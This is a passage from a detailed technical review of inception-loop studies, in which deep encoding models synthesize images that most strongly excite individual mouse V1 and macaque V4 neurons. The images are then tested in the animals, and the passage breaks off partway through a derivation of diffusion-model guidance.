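Sharing the core makes the fitting practical. A few thousand noisy responses from one neuron are little data for training a deep network, but all the neurons contribute to training the core, and each adds only a location and a list of weights to fit. The same 6,000 presentations can be used for every neuron in the recording, whereas a direct search with 3,000 presentations for each of 150 neurons would need 450,000.

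### What 77.8 percent of the noise ceiling means

Walker and colleagues report that the model reached 77.8 percent of the achievable performance. To estimate what was achievable, they used the 100 repeated photographs, which they had kept out of the training data. For each neuron, they correlated the response to one showing of a photograph with the average response to the other nine. This "oracle" correlation measures how well a neuron's own responses predict one another. The 77.8 percent is the slope of a straight line through the origin, fitted to the model's correlation against the oracle correlation for all the neurons.

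A neuron with an oracle correlation of 0.50 would thus typically have a model correlation of about 0.39. The 77.8 percent figure compares correlations and is not the share of the response that the model explains. Explained variance depends on the square of the correlation, so the model explains about 61 percent as much variance as the oracle does. The oracle's average of nine showings still contains some noise, so a perfect model could do slightly better than the oracle.

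For this measurement, the researchers fixed the gaze and behavior inputs at their average values. The oracle does not account for whether the mouse was running, so a model that did could have scored above 100 percent.

A linear version of the model, with the nonlinear steps removed from the core, did worse. But both scores were measured only on natural photographs, and MEIs are synthesized images. A model can fit its data well and still be wrong about which image most excites the neuron, as with the toy neuron whose response fell at high brightness. Walker and colleagues make the same point about deep networks in general, which is why they went back to the animals to test the MEIs.

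### Finding the same neurons again

To show an MEI to the neuron it was made for, the researchers had to find that neuron again on another day. Before each session, they recorded a detailed three-dimensional image of the tissue. A program shifted, rotated and stretched each imaging plane until it best matched this image, which gave every cell a position in three dimensions. The researchers paired each target neuron with the nearest cell from the other day, repeated the matching with several three-dimensional images, and kept the most frequent pairing.

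As a check, they showed the same set of photographs on different days, and the matched cells responded similarly. They also moved the screen so that the center of the neurons' combined receptive field was in the same place each day, to within about 2.5 degrees.

A wrongly matched neuron would have been shown another cell's MEI, which would usually have weakened its response. Matching errors are therefore unlikely to have created the MEIs' advantage.

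### Synthesis with a hand-written prior

The researchers trained four copies of the network on the same recordings, each with different random starting weights. Overnight, a program synthesized the MEIs, starting from random noise and using the gradient of the predicted response averaged over the four networks. At each step, it filtered this gradient to weaken the fine detail, added it to the image and blurred the result slightly. It stopped when the image no longer changed. One step was

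xₜ₊₁ = Bₜ[xₜ + ε · F(¼ Σₖ ∂f̂ₖ/∂xₜ)],

where f̂ₖ is the prediction of network k, F is the filter on the gradient, and Bₜ is the blur, which became weaker at each step.

The filter F weakens high spatial frequencies only mildly relative to low ones. It multiplies each wave pattern in the gradient by a factor proportional to ω⁻⁰·², where ω is the pattern's spatial frequency, so the factor for a pattern with ten times the frequency is 63 percent as large.

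A Gaussian blur with a width of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of a wave pattern with angular frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). With σ at one pixel, stripes repeating every eight pixels keep 73 percent of their contrast, while stripes repeating every two pixels keep less than 1 percent. The loss compounds over many steps unless the gradient keeps restoring the stripes. Reducing the blur during the search therefore lets the coarse layout form first and fine detail later.

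Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain how blurring the image differs from filtering the gradient. Blurring penalizes high frequencies, which suppresses real edges along with noise. Filtering the gradient doesn't move the peaks, but it changes the route of the search and can affect which peak the search reaches.

Averaging over four networks also works as a kind of prior. A pattern that excites only one network counts a quarter as much as a pattern that excites all four equally. But all four learned from the same responses, so averaging can't remove errors they share.

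The method also restricted the MEIs in less obvious ways. The model worked with images of only 64 by 36 pixels. On a 25-inch screen 15 centimeters from the eye, each pixel covers about 3 degrees at the center of the screen, so no MEI could contain stripes that repeat more often than about every 6 or 7 degrees. Training also penalized abrupt changes within the filters of the network's first layer. Walker and colleagues chose the strength of the gradient filter by looking at the resulting images, so the MEIs partly reflect their judgment of what an MEI should look like.

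All of these choices except the last favor smooth images, such as soft blobs or broad stripes, but many of the MEIs had sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dots or curved strokes. The prior therefore can't easily explain the MEIs' complexity, whereas similar features in an evolved image could come from a generator that readily draws contours and textures.

An error in the encoding model could still explain these patterns. The checkerboards are especially suspect, because Olah and colleagues found that network layers that skip or pool pixels can create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and some versions of the readout in the mouse model did shrink the feature maps. Only the neurons' responses could show whether the patterns mattered.

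### Testing the MEIs in the mice

Walker and colleagues gave all the MEIs the same average brightness and overall contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values. This avoids one of the doubts about the images evolved using macaque neurons' responses, which may have driven the neurons partly because of their high contrast.

They made MEIs for 150 neurons in each mouse and showed every MEI 20 times. This let them compare each neuron's response to its own MEI with its responses to the 149 made for other neurons. The neurons generally responded most to their own MEIs, so the MEIs were not just images that would strongly excite any V1 neuron. The correlation between predicted and observed responses to the MEIs averaged 0.68.

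The main tests compared each neuron's MEI with four other images. One was the linear receptive field, made by applying the same synthesis to the linear model. Another was the Gabor with the highest predicted response in the nonlinear model. The other two came from a single photograph, chosen from 5,000 new ones because the model predicted it would excite the neuron most when a mask hid everything outside the area of the MEI. The researchers tested both the masked patch and the full photograph.

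| Comparison image | Mice | Neurons | Stronger response to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the other image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 5 | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 1 | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked natural patch | 1 | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Full photograph of that patch | 1 | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The MEIs had a clear advantage in every comparison. Only 10 of 750 neurons significantly favored the linear receptive field, and only 2 of 150 favored the Gabor. Chance could explain these exceptions, since at p < 0.05 it would produce about 19 and 4 significant results in the wrong direction, respectively.

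Eleven neurons responded more strongly to the masked natural patch than to the MEI. That is more than expected by chance, so the patch probably was the better stimulus for some of them. The most likely reason is an error in the model, since the same model was used to select the patch and generate the MEI.

The full photograph is harder to interpret as a control. It was the best photograph when masked, but another might have worked better unmasked. It also stimulated the area around the receptive field, and such stimulation often suppresses V1 neurons.

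The last three comparisons come from the same 150 neurons in one mouse. They are good evidence that the model's predictions held in that animal, but we can learn little from them about how much mice differ.

### Was the Gabor control fair?

Even if a neuron's MEI drives it more strongly than its linear receptive field does, the neuron may still prefer a Gabor. The energy model is a standard description of V1 neurons that respond to stripes regardless of their exact position. It sums the squared outputs of two Gabor filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. The best image for such a neuron is a Gabor, but the neuron responds equally to an image and its negative, so a linear model fitted to its responses recovers almost no receptive field. A Gabor-like MEI would then easily drive the neuron more strongly than the linear receptive field does.

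Comparing the MEI with the best Gabor avoids this problem. Walker and colleagues used Gabors of the form

I(x, y) = exp{−[(x − μₓ)² + (y − μ_y)²] / 2σ²} · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ],

where μₓ and μ_y set the position, σ the size, θ the orientation, λ the width of the stripes and φ their offset. A program tried combinations of all six values for each neuron.

This formula has only one σ, so every Gabor has a round outline. A neuron that prefers long, narrow stripes would respond more strongly to an elongated Gabor, which the search did not include. Some of the MEIs' advantage could come from this restriction. It would not explain the corners or checkerboards in the MEIs, but a test with elongated Gabors would give a better estimate of how many neurons respond best to such features.

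### Why a better stimulus can be a worse filter

The researchers also used each neuron's MEI and linear receptive field as filters to predict its responses to the 100 test photographs. For each prediction, they multiplied the filter with the photograph pixel by pixel and summed the results. The linear receptive fields predicted the responses better, even though the MEIs drove the neurons more strongly.

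These results are compatible because a linear filter has to predict responses across many ordinary images, while an MEI is a single image that maximizes the response. Suppose a neuron responds to two edges that meet at a corner, and its response above baseline is 10a + 20ab, where a and b are the contrasts of the two edges. If a and b vary independently around zero across photographs, the 20ab term averages out for any value of a, because b is as often negative as positive. The best linear prediction is then 10a, so the linear receptive field contains only the first edge.

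If the total contrast is fixed so that a² + b² = 1, the first edge alone gives a response of 10. An image with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 gives 8 + 9.6 = 17.6, so the best stimulus is close to a corner with both edges. But when the corner is used as a filter, its predictions correlate with the responses only 80 percent as well as those of the first edge, because the corner includes the second edge, which on its own has no relation to the response.

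Another analysis supports this explanation. Walker and colleagues fitted a linear model to the nonlinear network's predicted responses, and the resulting receptive fields looked almost identical to those fitted directly to the neurons' responses. The network had therefore learned the same linear part, and the MEIs were more effective because of how the network combined features.

### How common are the preferred features in photographs?

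The best masked patches closely resembled the MEIs, although the search covered only 5,000 photographs. Walker and colleagues conclude that the MEIs' features are common in natural scenes. But they used the same model to select the patches and synthesize the MEIs, so some resemblance was to be expected.

Their other figures suggest that highly effective patches are rare, though weak versions of these features may be common. On average, 1.6 percent of the images produced more than half the response to the MEI, and 0.04 percent produced more than three quarters. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) later screened 41 million natural image patches on a similar model and found that 0.006 percent produced at least 85 percent of the response to the MEI.

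### How far the result generalizes

Walker and colleagues conclude that mouse V1 neurons prefer features more complex than simple edges, but the way they chose the neurons limits how widely this applies. They kept neurons that responded reliably and that both the linear and the nonlinear model predicted well. After they removed cells that were too close together, 206 to 346 neurons remained per mouse. From these, they chose the 150 for which the nonlinear model most outperformed the linear one.

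That last step favors neurons whose MEIs differ from their linear receptive fields. If the linear model predicts a neuron's responses nearly as well as the nonlinear model does, the neuron's MEI will probably resemble its linear receptive field, which may well be a Gabor. Such neurons were the least likely to enter the sample. The researchers used 750 of 1,476 eligible neurons, so they left out about half, the ones that a simple description fit best.

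Requiring good linear predictions excludes neurons that a linear model can't describe at all, including those that fit the energy model, whose preferred images would be Gabors. It may also exclude neurons with even more complicated preferences. The sample is therefore not simply the most nonlinear neurons in V1, but it isn't representative either, so the proportion of its MEIs with complex features can't be used to estimate the proportion in V1. The data better support the narrower claim the researchers made in a Medical Xpress (2019) news report on the study, that checkerboards or sharp corners were the best stimulus for "some neurons".

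Ustyuzhaninov, Burg and colleagues (2022), in *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations in the mouse primary visual cortex*, later modeled a broader sample of up to 2,000 neurons from each of seven mice, and many MEIs still differed strikingly from Gabors. But when they grouped neurons by response properties, some groups preferred several parallel stripes, much like a Gabor, while others preferred round, symmetrical patterns. They did not show these MEIs to the mice, so this evidence depends on the model.

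Gratings provide evidence that doesn't depend on synthesized images. If a neuron's receptive field is a Gabor, small grating patches should reveal the same preferred orientation in every part of it. *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* (Fu, Pierzchlewicz et al., 2024) found that the preferred orientation in mouse V1 could differ by up to 90 degrees between parts of one receptive field. The variation was related to how far the neuron departed from its best-fitting Gabor, and it appeared in both calcium and spike recordings.

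Fu and colleagues also synthesized MEIs for neurons in macaque V1, and most of these did look like Gabors. This suggests that the corners and checkerboards in the mouse MEIs were not artifacts of model-guided search, since such artifacts should have appeared in macaques too. The difference between species also means that the mouse result should not be extended to primate V1.

Both of these later studies include researchers from the 2019 team. An earlier study from another laboratory also suggests a departure from the standard description, but a milder one. In *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016) found that a neuron's orientation selectivity changed with the spatial frequency of the stripes, which they could explain with asymmetric Gabor receptive fields. We therefore have good evidence that a standard Gabor describes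 many mouse V1 neurons poorly, but less evidence about how many of them prefer anything as elaborate as a checkerboard.

### Stable MEIs and variable evolutions

Walker and colleagues got MEIs of much the same shape when they repeated the synthesis from different random noise, whereas repeated evolutions for a macaque neuron produced similar but visibly different images.

Much of this difference comes from the method, because a search on an encoding model has no noisy responses or time limit. But IT neurons may also tolerate more image variation than V1 neurons do, so we can't tell from the two sets of experiments how much of the difference is due to the search.

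Walker and colleagues take the stability as a sign that the search does not get stuck on lower peaks and that the selected neurons have few obvious invariances, meaning changes to the image that leave the response high. The prior could also explain the stability. All the runs began with the same kind of noise, and the strong early blur removed most of the fine differences between them, so they may have followed similar paths even if the model had other peaks. Starting from varied photographs, or with less blur, would have been a harder test.

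Checking stability across starting points also can't reveal errors in the model, because every run would repeat them. Walker and colleagues found that the MEIs were also stable across days, which is more reassuring because the noise in the recordings would have differed between days.

This procedure doesn't reward finding different images that excite the neuron nearly as much as the MEI. Ding and colleagues later added such a reward, and found many neurons in mouse V1 that each responded strongly to a set of dissimilar images.

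## Different images that excite the same mouse neuron

An MEI is one image that strongly excites a neuron, but it doesn't show which changes to that image would leave the response high. The standard example comes from V1, where a simple cell responds to light and dark stripes only when they fall in the right places, while a complex cell, which the energy model describes, responds to them wherever they fall. Activation maximization returns a single Gabor patch for either cell, so their MEIs don't distinguish them.

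Repeating the search may not reveal a neuron's invariance. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) simulated a complex cell whose response stayed above 80 percent of its maximum at every stripe position but was slightly higher at one. Four of six searches from random noise ended at that position. The stable MEIs in the original inception loop are therefore weak evidence that those neurons lacked invariances.

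A neuron's invariance can be defined through the set of images that excite it nearly as much as the MEI, x*:

S_c = {x : f(x) ≥ c · f(x*)}.

With c = 0.85, the set contains every image that evokes at least 85 percent of the response to the MEI. Every neuron has many such images, because tiny changes to the MEI hardly affect the response. Neurons differ in how dissimilar the images in the set can be.

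### Rewarding difference as well as activation

Cadena and colleagues searched for n images at once and maximized

L = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) + α · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ · minᵢ,ⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term rewards activation. The second is an image prior, where P is the probability of an image according to a model of natural photographs. The third rewards the distance d between the two most similar images, and λ controls the tradeoff between activation and variety.

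Rewarding the average distance instead could leave the images in clusters. Suppose six stripe patterns differ only in position, so that they lie on a circle of radius 1. If they are evenly spaced, the average squared distance between two of them is 2.4. The average is also 2.4 if they form two clusters of three identical images on opposite sides of the circle. But the smallest distance is 1 for the evenly spaced patterns and 0 for the clusters.

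In one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, this method increased the smallest distance between images 2- to 100-fold while keeping average activation above 90 percent of its original value. Units in an untrained copy of the network showed much less invariance, so most of the invariance came from training.

Ding and colleagues adapted the method to neurons in mouse V1. For each neuron they synthesized 20 images, which they call varied exciting inputs (VEIs), by minimizing

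L = (1/20) · Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_MEI, 0) − λ · minᵢ,ⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r_MEI is the predicted response to the MEI, and d is the pixel distance within the area of the MEI. An image at 80 percent of the MEI response adds a penalty of 0.05 to the sum, while an image at 90 percent adds none. Once all the images pass 85 percent, the search can improve only by making them more different.

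The search started from 20 copies of the MEI with different random noise added. It blurred the gradient and kept brightness and contrast fixed, but used no model of photographs. Ding and colleagues repeated the search with many values of λ and kept the largest value at which all 20 images stayed above the threshold.

### Showing the varied images to the mice

The study followed the original inception loop, using the same number of photographs and nearly the same encoding model, but recorded from 14 mice. Across 33,714 neurons, the median normalized correlation was 0.71. Normalized correlation is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise.

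Ding and colleagues first tested the method on simulated simple and complex cells with noisy responses. They fitted the same kind of encoding model to these cells and recovered the expected images, with stripes in one position for simple cells and in many positions for complex cells. They then rated each real neuron on a diversity index, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. The real neurons formed a continuum between the two.

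The main in vivo test covered 500 neurons in eight mice. Each VEI was shown once and each MEI 20 times. On average, the VEIs evoked 75 percent of the response to the MEI, significantly less than the 85 percent the researchers had aimed for. This shortfall is unsurprising, because the search pushes images away from the MEI until their predicted response barely meets the target, which favors images whose responses the model overestimates.

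In two other mice, Ding and colleagues showed individual VEIs 20 times each. Only 274 of 1,490 evoked significantly less than 85 percent of the MEI response, but a test with 20 noisy responses per image misses many real shortfalls. Their calculation of the test's sensitivity suggests that individual VEIs typically evoked 64 to 73 percent of the MEI response. That is still strong, since only 0.17 percent of the natural patches they screened on the model exceeded 64 percent.

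To test whether the VEIs worked simply because they resembled the MEI, the researchers used control images that were closer to the MEI in pixel distance than any of the VEIs. Some were MEIs altered in random directions, and others were patches of photographs. In 318 neurons, the altered MEIs evoked 55 percent of the response to the VEIs, and the photographs evoked 63 percent. The neurons therefore tolerated particular kinds of change much better than others.

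The researchers also considered whether mice, whose eyesight is poor, could tell the VEIs apart. For each neuron, they showed two VEIs repeatedly and trained a classifier to identify them from the activity of the whole V1 population. Its median accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The V1 population therefore carries information about differences that have little effect on the single neuron's response, but this does not show that the mouse perceives them.

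The VEIs also changed little when Ding and colleagues used other starting images, distance measures and model architectures. In one variant, they trained a small generator from scratch for each neuron, using only the encoding model's predictions. It learned to turn points in a one- or two-dimensional space into images, so that moving through the space changed the image smoothly. Because this generator was never trained on photographs, its agreement with the other methods makes it unlikely that the VEIs depend on one synthesis method, although it cannot rule out errors that the encoding models share.

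In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers favored neurons with unusually varied VEIs. In the other five, they chose randomly among neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well, and the findings held in those mice too.

### A receptive field in two parts

In many sets of VEIs, one part of the receptive field contained nearly the same pattern in all 20 images, while the rest contained different pieces of the same texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. These sets fitted neither a simple nor a complex cell. In *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding (2022) had earlier described the invariance as a shift of phase, or stripe position, within a limited region.

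For example, suppose the left half of a neuron's receptive field prefers broad light and dark bands in one position, and the right half prefers fine stripes in any position. Its response is

r = 30 · cos φ + 70 · q,

where φ is how far the bands have shifted, with 360 degrees for a full cycle, and q is the contrast of the fine stripes, from 0 to 1. The MEI has φ = 0 and q = 1, and gives a response of 100. Sliding the fine stripes leaves the response at 100. Sliding the bands by a quarter of a cycle lowers it to 70, and by half a cycle to 40. To keep the response at 85 or more, the bands can shift by at most 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. The VEIs would therefore show the fine stripes in many positions and the bands in almost the same place.

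To test whether this description fits real neurons, Ding and colleagues built new images from the formula

VEI = m_V · T + m_F · x*.

The mask m_F keeps the fixed part of the MEI, and the mask m_V selects the variable part, which the researchers filled with a random piece of a texture, T. They assigned the pixels that varied most across the original VEIs to the variable part, tried several sizes for it, and optimized a texture for each size. They kept the size that best combined strong predicted responses with variety.

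In vivo, these two-part images evoked 86 percent of the response to the original VEIs, while images that filled the whole receptive field with texture evoked only 31 percent. The two-part images had an advantage because they contained a piece of the MEI, but they still drove neurons well after the researchers excluded those for which that piece made up most of the image.

Both the fixed and variable parts of the MEI contributed to the response. Masking out the fixed part left 74 percent of the response, and masking out the variable part left 33 percent, close to the example neuron's 70 and 30 percent. The masks left some of the masked pattern visible, so the true contributions may be larger. In the two-part images, replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs lowered the response to 55 percent, and using another neuron's texture lowered it to 74 percent.

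An error in estimating the mouse's gaze could make a neuron appear to tolerate shifts. But such an error should affect the whole receptive field, and encoding models trained only on trials with little eye movement gave similar results. Calcium imaging might also have mixed signals from two cells with different preferences. Ding and colleagues therefore fitted models to electrode recordings of 364 units in V1 and found similar invariance. The invariance did not depend on how much spikes from other cells contaminated a unit's signal.

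They suggest that bipartite neurons help to detect the boundaries of objects. In about 77 percent of the neurons they analyzed, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, as might happen where a feathered bird meets a blurred background. To test the idea in simulation, they took outlines from bird photographs and filled the bird and the background with gratings. For 99.1 percent of 1,200 V1 neurons, the image with the highest predicted response contained a boundary, compared with 17 percent of simulated simple cells and 25 percent of simulated complex cells. This difference comes entirely from the encoding model, and responses to boundaries do not show that the mouse uses these neurons to separate objects from backgrounds.

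### An MEI for a quiet mouse and an active one

The response to an image also depends on the animal's state, so a more complete definition of the MEI is

x*(s) = argmax f(x, s),

where s is the state. Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022), in *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, found that the same V1 neuron can have MEIs of different colors when a mouse is quiet and when it is active.

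They showed mice photographs in ultraviolet and green light, the two ranges to which mouse cones are most sensitive. Their encoding model also received the mouse's running speed, its pupil size and the change in pupil size. After training, they synthesized one MEI with these inputs set to values typical of a quiet mouse with a small pupil, and another with values typical of a running mouse with a large pupil. They did not need to control the animals' behavior, because the model had learned from spontaneous changes in it.

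In the quiet state, nearly all neurons preferred images with more green than ultraviolet. In the active state, the MEIs shifted toward ultraviolet in all six mice. Neurons toward the back of V1, which respond to the upper visual field, came to prefer ultraviolet, while those toward the front mostly still preferred green. The spatial pattern of the MEIs hardly changed. In four of the mice, the color shift appeared within a second of the change in state.

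Pupil dilation caused the shift toward ultraviolet. When Franke and colleagues dilated the pupil with atropine eye drops, preferences shifted toward ultraviolet even in mice that were not running. When they constricted it with carbachol, running no longer caused a significant shift, although it still strengthened the neurons' responses. A pupil with ten times the area lets in about ten times as much light, enough to shift vision from rods, which are most sensitive to green, toward cones. Dimming the screen while the pupil stayed dilated moved the preferences back toward green. The MEI therefore reflects the whole pathway from the screen through the eye to the neuron, and its color can change even if the cortex does not.

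In the first of two in vivo experiments, an inception loop with 150 neurons, more than 65 percent of the neurons responded most strongly to their own MEI. This supported the encoding model but did not test the color shift. To test the shift, the researchers used a standard pattern of scattered spots and compared trials with small and large pupils. Neurons in the middle and back of V1 showed the shift, while those at the front showed it only when the comparison used more extreme pupil sizes.

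Ignoring the animal's behavioral state can produce an image that is not the most exciting one in either state. Suppose a neuron's response is 10g in the quiet state and 10u in the active state, where g and u are the green and ultraviolet contrasts and g² + u² = 1. If both states are equally common, a model without behavioral inputs would predict the average, 5g + 5u, and its MEI would have g = u = 0.71. That image evokes a response of 7.1 in each state, but a purely green image would evoke 10 in the quiet state, as would a purely ultraviolet image in the active state. The shifts in real neurons were less extreme, but an MEI should still be reported with its behavioral condition and light level.

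### A foundation model of mouse visual cortex

Encoding models often predict responses poorly for images unlike those they learned from. One possible remedy is to train on far more data. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, pooled recordings from many mice to train a foundation model, a large model that researchers can adapt to new cases with little extra data. (The first author is Eric Wang, not the Wang who compared DeePSim and BigGAN.)

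Like the encoding model in the original inception loop, this model has four parts: a shared core, a readout for each neuron, and two parts that account for gaze and behavior. Its core also keeps a memory of earlier frames because this model, unlike the original, predicts responses to video.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video, from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas of eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to four new mice. For comparison, they trained a complete model on each new mouse's data alone. They also applied the core to recordings from MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons in one mouse and then mapped the connections between them.

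| Test (scores are median normalized correlations) | Trained on one animal's data | With the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Training video needed to exceed 0.65 on natural video | More than 60 minutes | Less than 30 minutes |
| Training video needed to exceed 0.55 on drifting Gabor patches | More than 60 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Score on natural video in the MICrONS recordings | 0.48–0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |

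No part of the model was trained on Gabor patches. The shared core also improved predictions for still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots, none of which were in the training data. In three further mice, Wang and colleagues compared each neuron's preferred orientation with the model's estimate. The median difference was 4 degrees for the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning, and 7 degrees for a broader group of 43 percent.

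These results show that an encoding model trained on natural video can predict much about responses to artificial patterns, but they only partly answer the worry about synthesized images. A normalized correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 percent of the variance that a perfect model could explain. Wang and colleagues also chose the test patterns in advance, not for their high predicted responses, so the test doesn't measure the bias toward overestimates that a search introduces.

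Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. If a model predicted twice the true response to every Gabor patch, its correlation for Gabor patches could still be perfect. But a search using that model might select a Gabor patch over a photograph that excites the neuron more.

*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) compares a foundation model's internal activity with that of the mouse visual system. It concludes that the model is only a "partial digital twin", because it predicts responses reasonably well but processes stimuli differently. An encoding model can find images that excite a neuron without working like a brain, but if it works differently, there is less reason to trust its predictions for unfamiliar images.

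Ding and colleagues ran a more direct test in three new mice. They fitted the foundation model to each mouse's responses to video and used it to predict responses to 5,100 photographs. They then trained a simpler image model on those predictions and used it to synthesize MEIs and VEIs. In 399 neurons, the VEIs evoked 80 percent of the response to the MEIs, close to the intended 85 percent. The MEIs also resembled those from a model trained directly on the mice's responses to photographs.

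This is good evidence that what a model learns from video can be used to produce effective still images for V1 neurons. But the 80 percent figure compares two kinds of image from the same model, so it does not show how close the MEIs came to the best possible image. Optimized videos and images for higher visual areas would need their own in vivo tests. MEIs for different behavioral states would too, ideally with each image shown in both states.

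### Invariance and synaptic connections

Synthesized images can also help researchers study how neurons are wired. In the MICrONS mouse, researchers recorded how more than 75,000 neurons responded to video, then reconstructed the same tissue with electron microscopy. They could not show those neurons new images afterward, so Ding and colleagues used the foundation model to synthesize the neurons' MEIs and VEIs.

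They analyzed 19 neurons in V1 that connected to 570 others, forming 706 connected pairs. For comparison, they used 18,162 pairs in which one neuron's output fiber passed within 5 micrometers of the other's dendrites without forming a synapse. The MEIs of connected pairs had an average similarity of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the unconnected pairs.

Ding and colleagues also tested Hubel and Wiesel's idea that neurons become more invariant by combining inputs from less invariant ones. The diversity index was on average 0.16 higher in the receiving neuron than in the sending neuron for connected pairs, and 0.14 higher for unconnected pairs (p = 0.04). Sending neurons with a lower diversity index tended to form more synapses for the same length of shared path (rank correlation −0.49, p = 0.03).

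Both results fit a hierarchy of invariance within one layer of V1, but the evidence is weak. Most of the rise also appeared in unconnected pairs, so only 0.02 of it depends on the connection. The analysis covers 19 sending neurons in one animal. The diversity index is also uncertain for individual neurons. In the three mice used to check the method, values from the foundation model correlated at only 0.46 with values from models trained directly on responses to photographs.

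## Model-guided and diffusion-guided images for macaque area V4

Researchers have used encoding models to synthesize images for macaque V4 both with and without a learned image prior, so the two methods can be compared in one cortical area. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo adjusted pixels directly, without a trained generator, and showed the images to monkeys. Another group later guided a diffusion model instead, but tested its images only in silico. (Direct searches can also drive V4 neurons, as Wang and Ponce found with DeePSim.)

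### Driving one site, or one site alone

Bashivan and colleagues published their experiments in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) describes the recordings, which came from three monkeys. The monkeys saw 640 grayscale images. Each image showed a computer-rendered object, such as a chair, a face or a plane, at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated photograph. Each image appeared 31 to 51 times, and the response was the number of spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

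The researchers then fitted encoding models that predicted each site's response from AlexNet's internal activity. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* (2019), they did this for 5 to 40 neurons at a time. They used these models to synthesize new images and showed them to the monkeys. The images contained curves and textures but no recognizable objects.

One goal, called stretching, was to drive a chosen neuron far beyond its usual response to natural images. On average, the synthesized images evoked about 40 percent more activity than natural images like those used to fit the models. This is good evidence that the method works in V4, but the natural images are a weak standard because they showed only 64 different objects. A search through thousands of varied photographs might have found stronger stimuli.

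The other goal was to drive one neuron while keeping its neighbors' activity low. MIT News reports that for most of the neurons tested, the researchers raised the target neuron's activity with little increase in the others.

Isolating one neuron is harder because nearby neurons often respond to some of the same features. Suppose the target fires at 60a + 40b spikes per second and its neighbor at 60a + 40c, where a, b and c are the nonnegative contrasts of three features and a² + b² + c² = 1. The target's MEI has a = 0.83 and b = 0.55, and it evokes 72 spikes per second from the target but also 50 from the neighbor. An image with only the second feature silences the neighbor, but the target then fires at only 40. The image that best isolates a neuron may therefore differ from its MEI. If two neurons had exactly the same preferences, no image could separate them, even with a perfect encoding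 model.

### Worse predictions for synthesized images

The encoding models were about 54 percent accurate for the synthesized images and nearly 90 percent accurate for natural ones, according to MIT News.

Ren and Bashivan examined this gap with 38 neural networks, including AlexNet. They fitted encoding models to the responses to natural images, then tested them on both natural and synthesized images. With ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses exceeded 0.6 at 85 percent of sites for natural images, but at only 38 percent for synthesized ones. At another 40 percent of sites, the correlation for synthesized images was below 0.4. Noisy recordings can't explain much of the difference, because the analysis included only sites with reliable responses.

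All the networks did worse on synthesized images than on natural ones. Their typical correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 for natural images and from 0.35 to 0.61 for synthesized ones.

Part of the original models' gap probably comes from the search, which favors images whose responses the encoding model overestimates. But most of the 38 networks were not used to make the images, so the search could not have selected for their particular errors. Their poor scores suggest that the images were also unfamiliar, although different networks may share some errors.

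When Ren and Bashivan fitted the ResNet-50 encoding model to responses to synthesized images, it predicted those responses better but was almost useless for natural images. The network's features could describe the neurons' responses to either kind of image, so they were not the main obstacle. However, fitting to one kind did not find a combination of features that worked for both. Fitting to a mixture of the two might help.

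A network's accuracy at recognizing objects was not significantly related to how well it predicted neural responses to the synthesized images. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images correctly despite small changes meant to mislead it, seemed more useful. The five networks that best predicted responses to synthesized images had all been trained this way, although stronger adversarial training did not always improve predictions.

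### Adding a diffusion prior

A learned prior might reduce the problem by keeping the search closer to photographs, where the encoding model is more accurate. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues tried this in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), using encoding models of 1,244 V4 neurons and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

To see how guidance works, start with the way a diffusion model learns. Training adds noise to a clean image x₀:

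xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise gets stronger. For one particular x₀, the possible noisy images form a bell-shaped distribution centered on √ᾱₜ · x₀, with variance 1 − ᾱₜ. The gradient of the log of its density is

−(xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x₀) / (1 − ᾱₜ) = −ε / √(1 − ᾱₜ).

The diffusion model sees only xₜ, and many clean images could have produced it. It therefore learns to predict the average noise, written ε_θ(xₜ, t). Averaging the gradient over the possible clean images in the same way gives

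∇ log pₜ(xₜ) = −ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ),

where pₜ is the distribution of all noisy images at that step. Removing the predicted noise thus moves the image toward more probable ones.

Now suppose the aim is to draw images from a different distribution, which favors those with a high predicted response r(x):

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s · r(x)) / Z.

Here p(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, s is the strength of the guidance, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Z disappears from the gradient because it does not depend on x:

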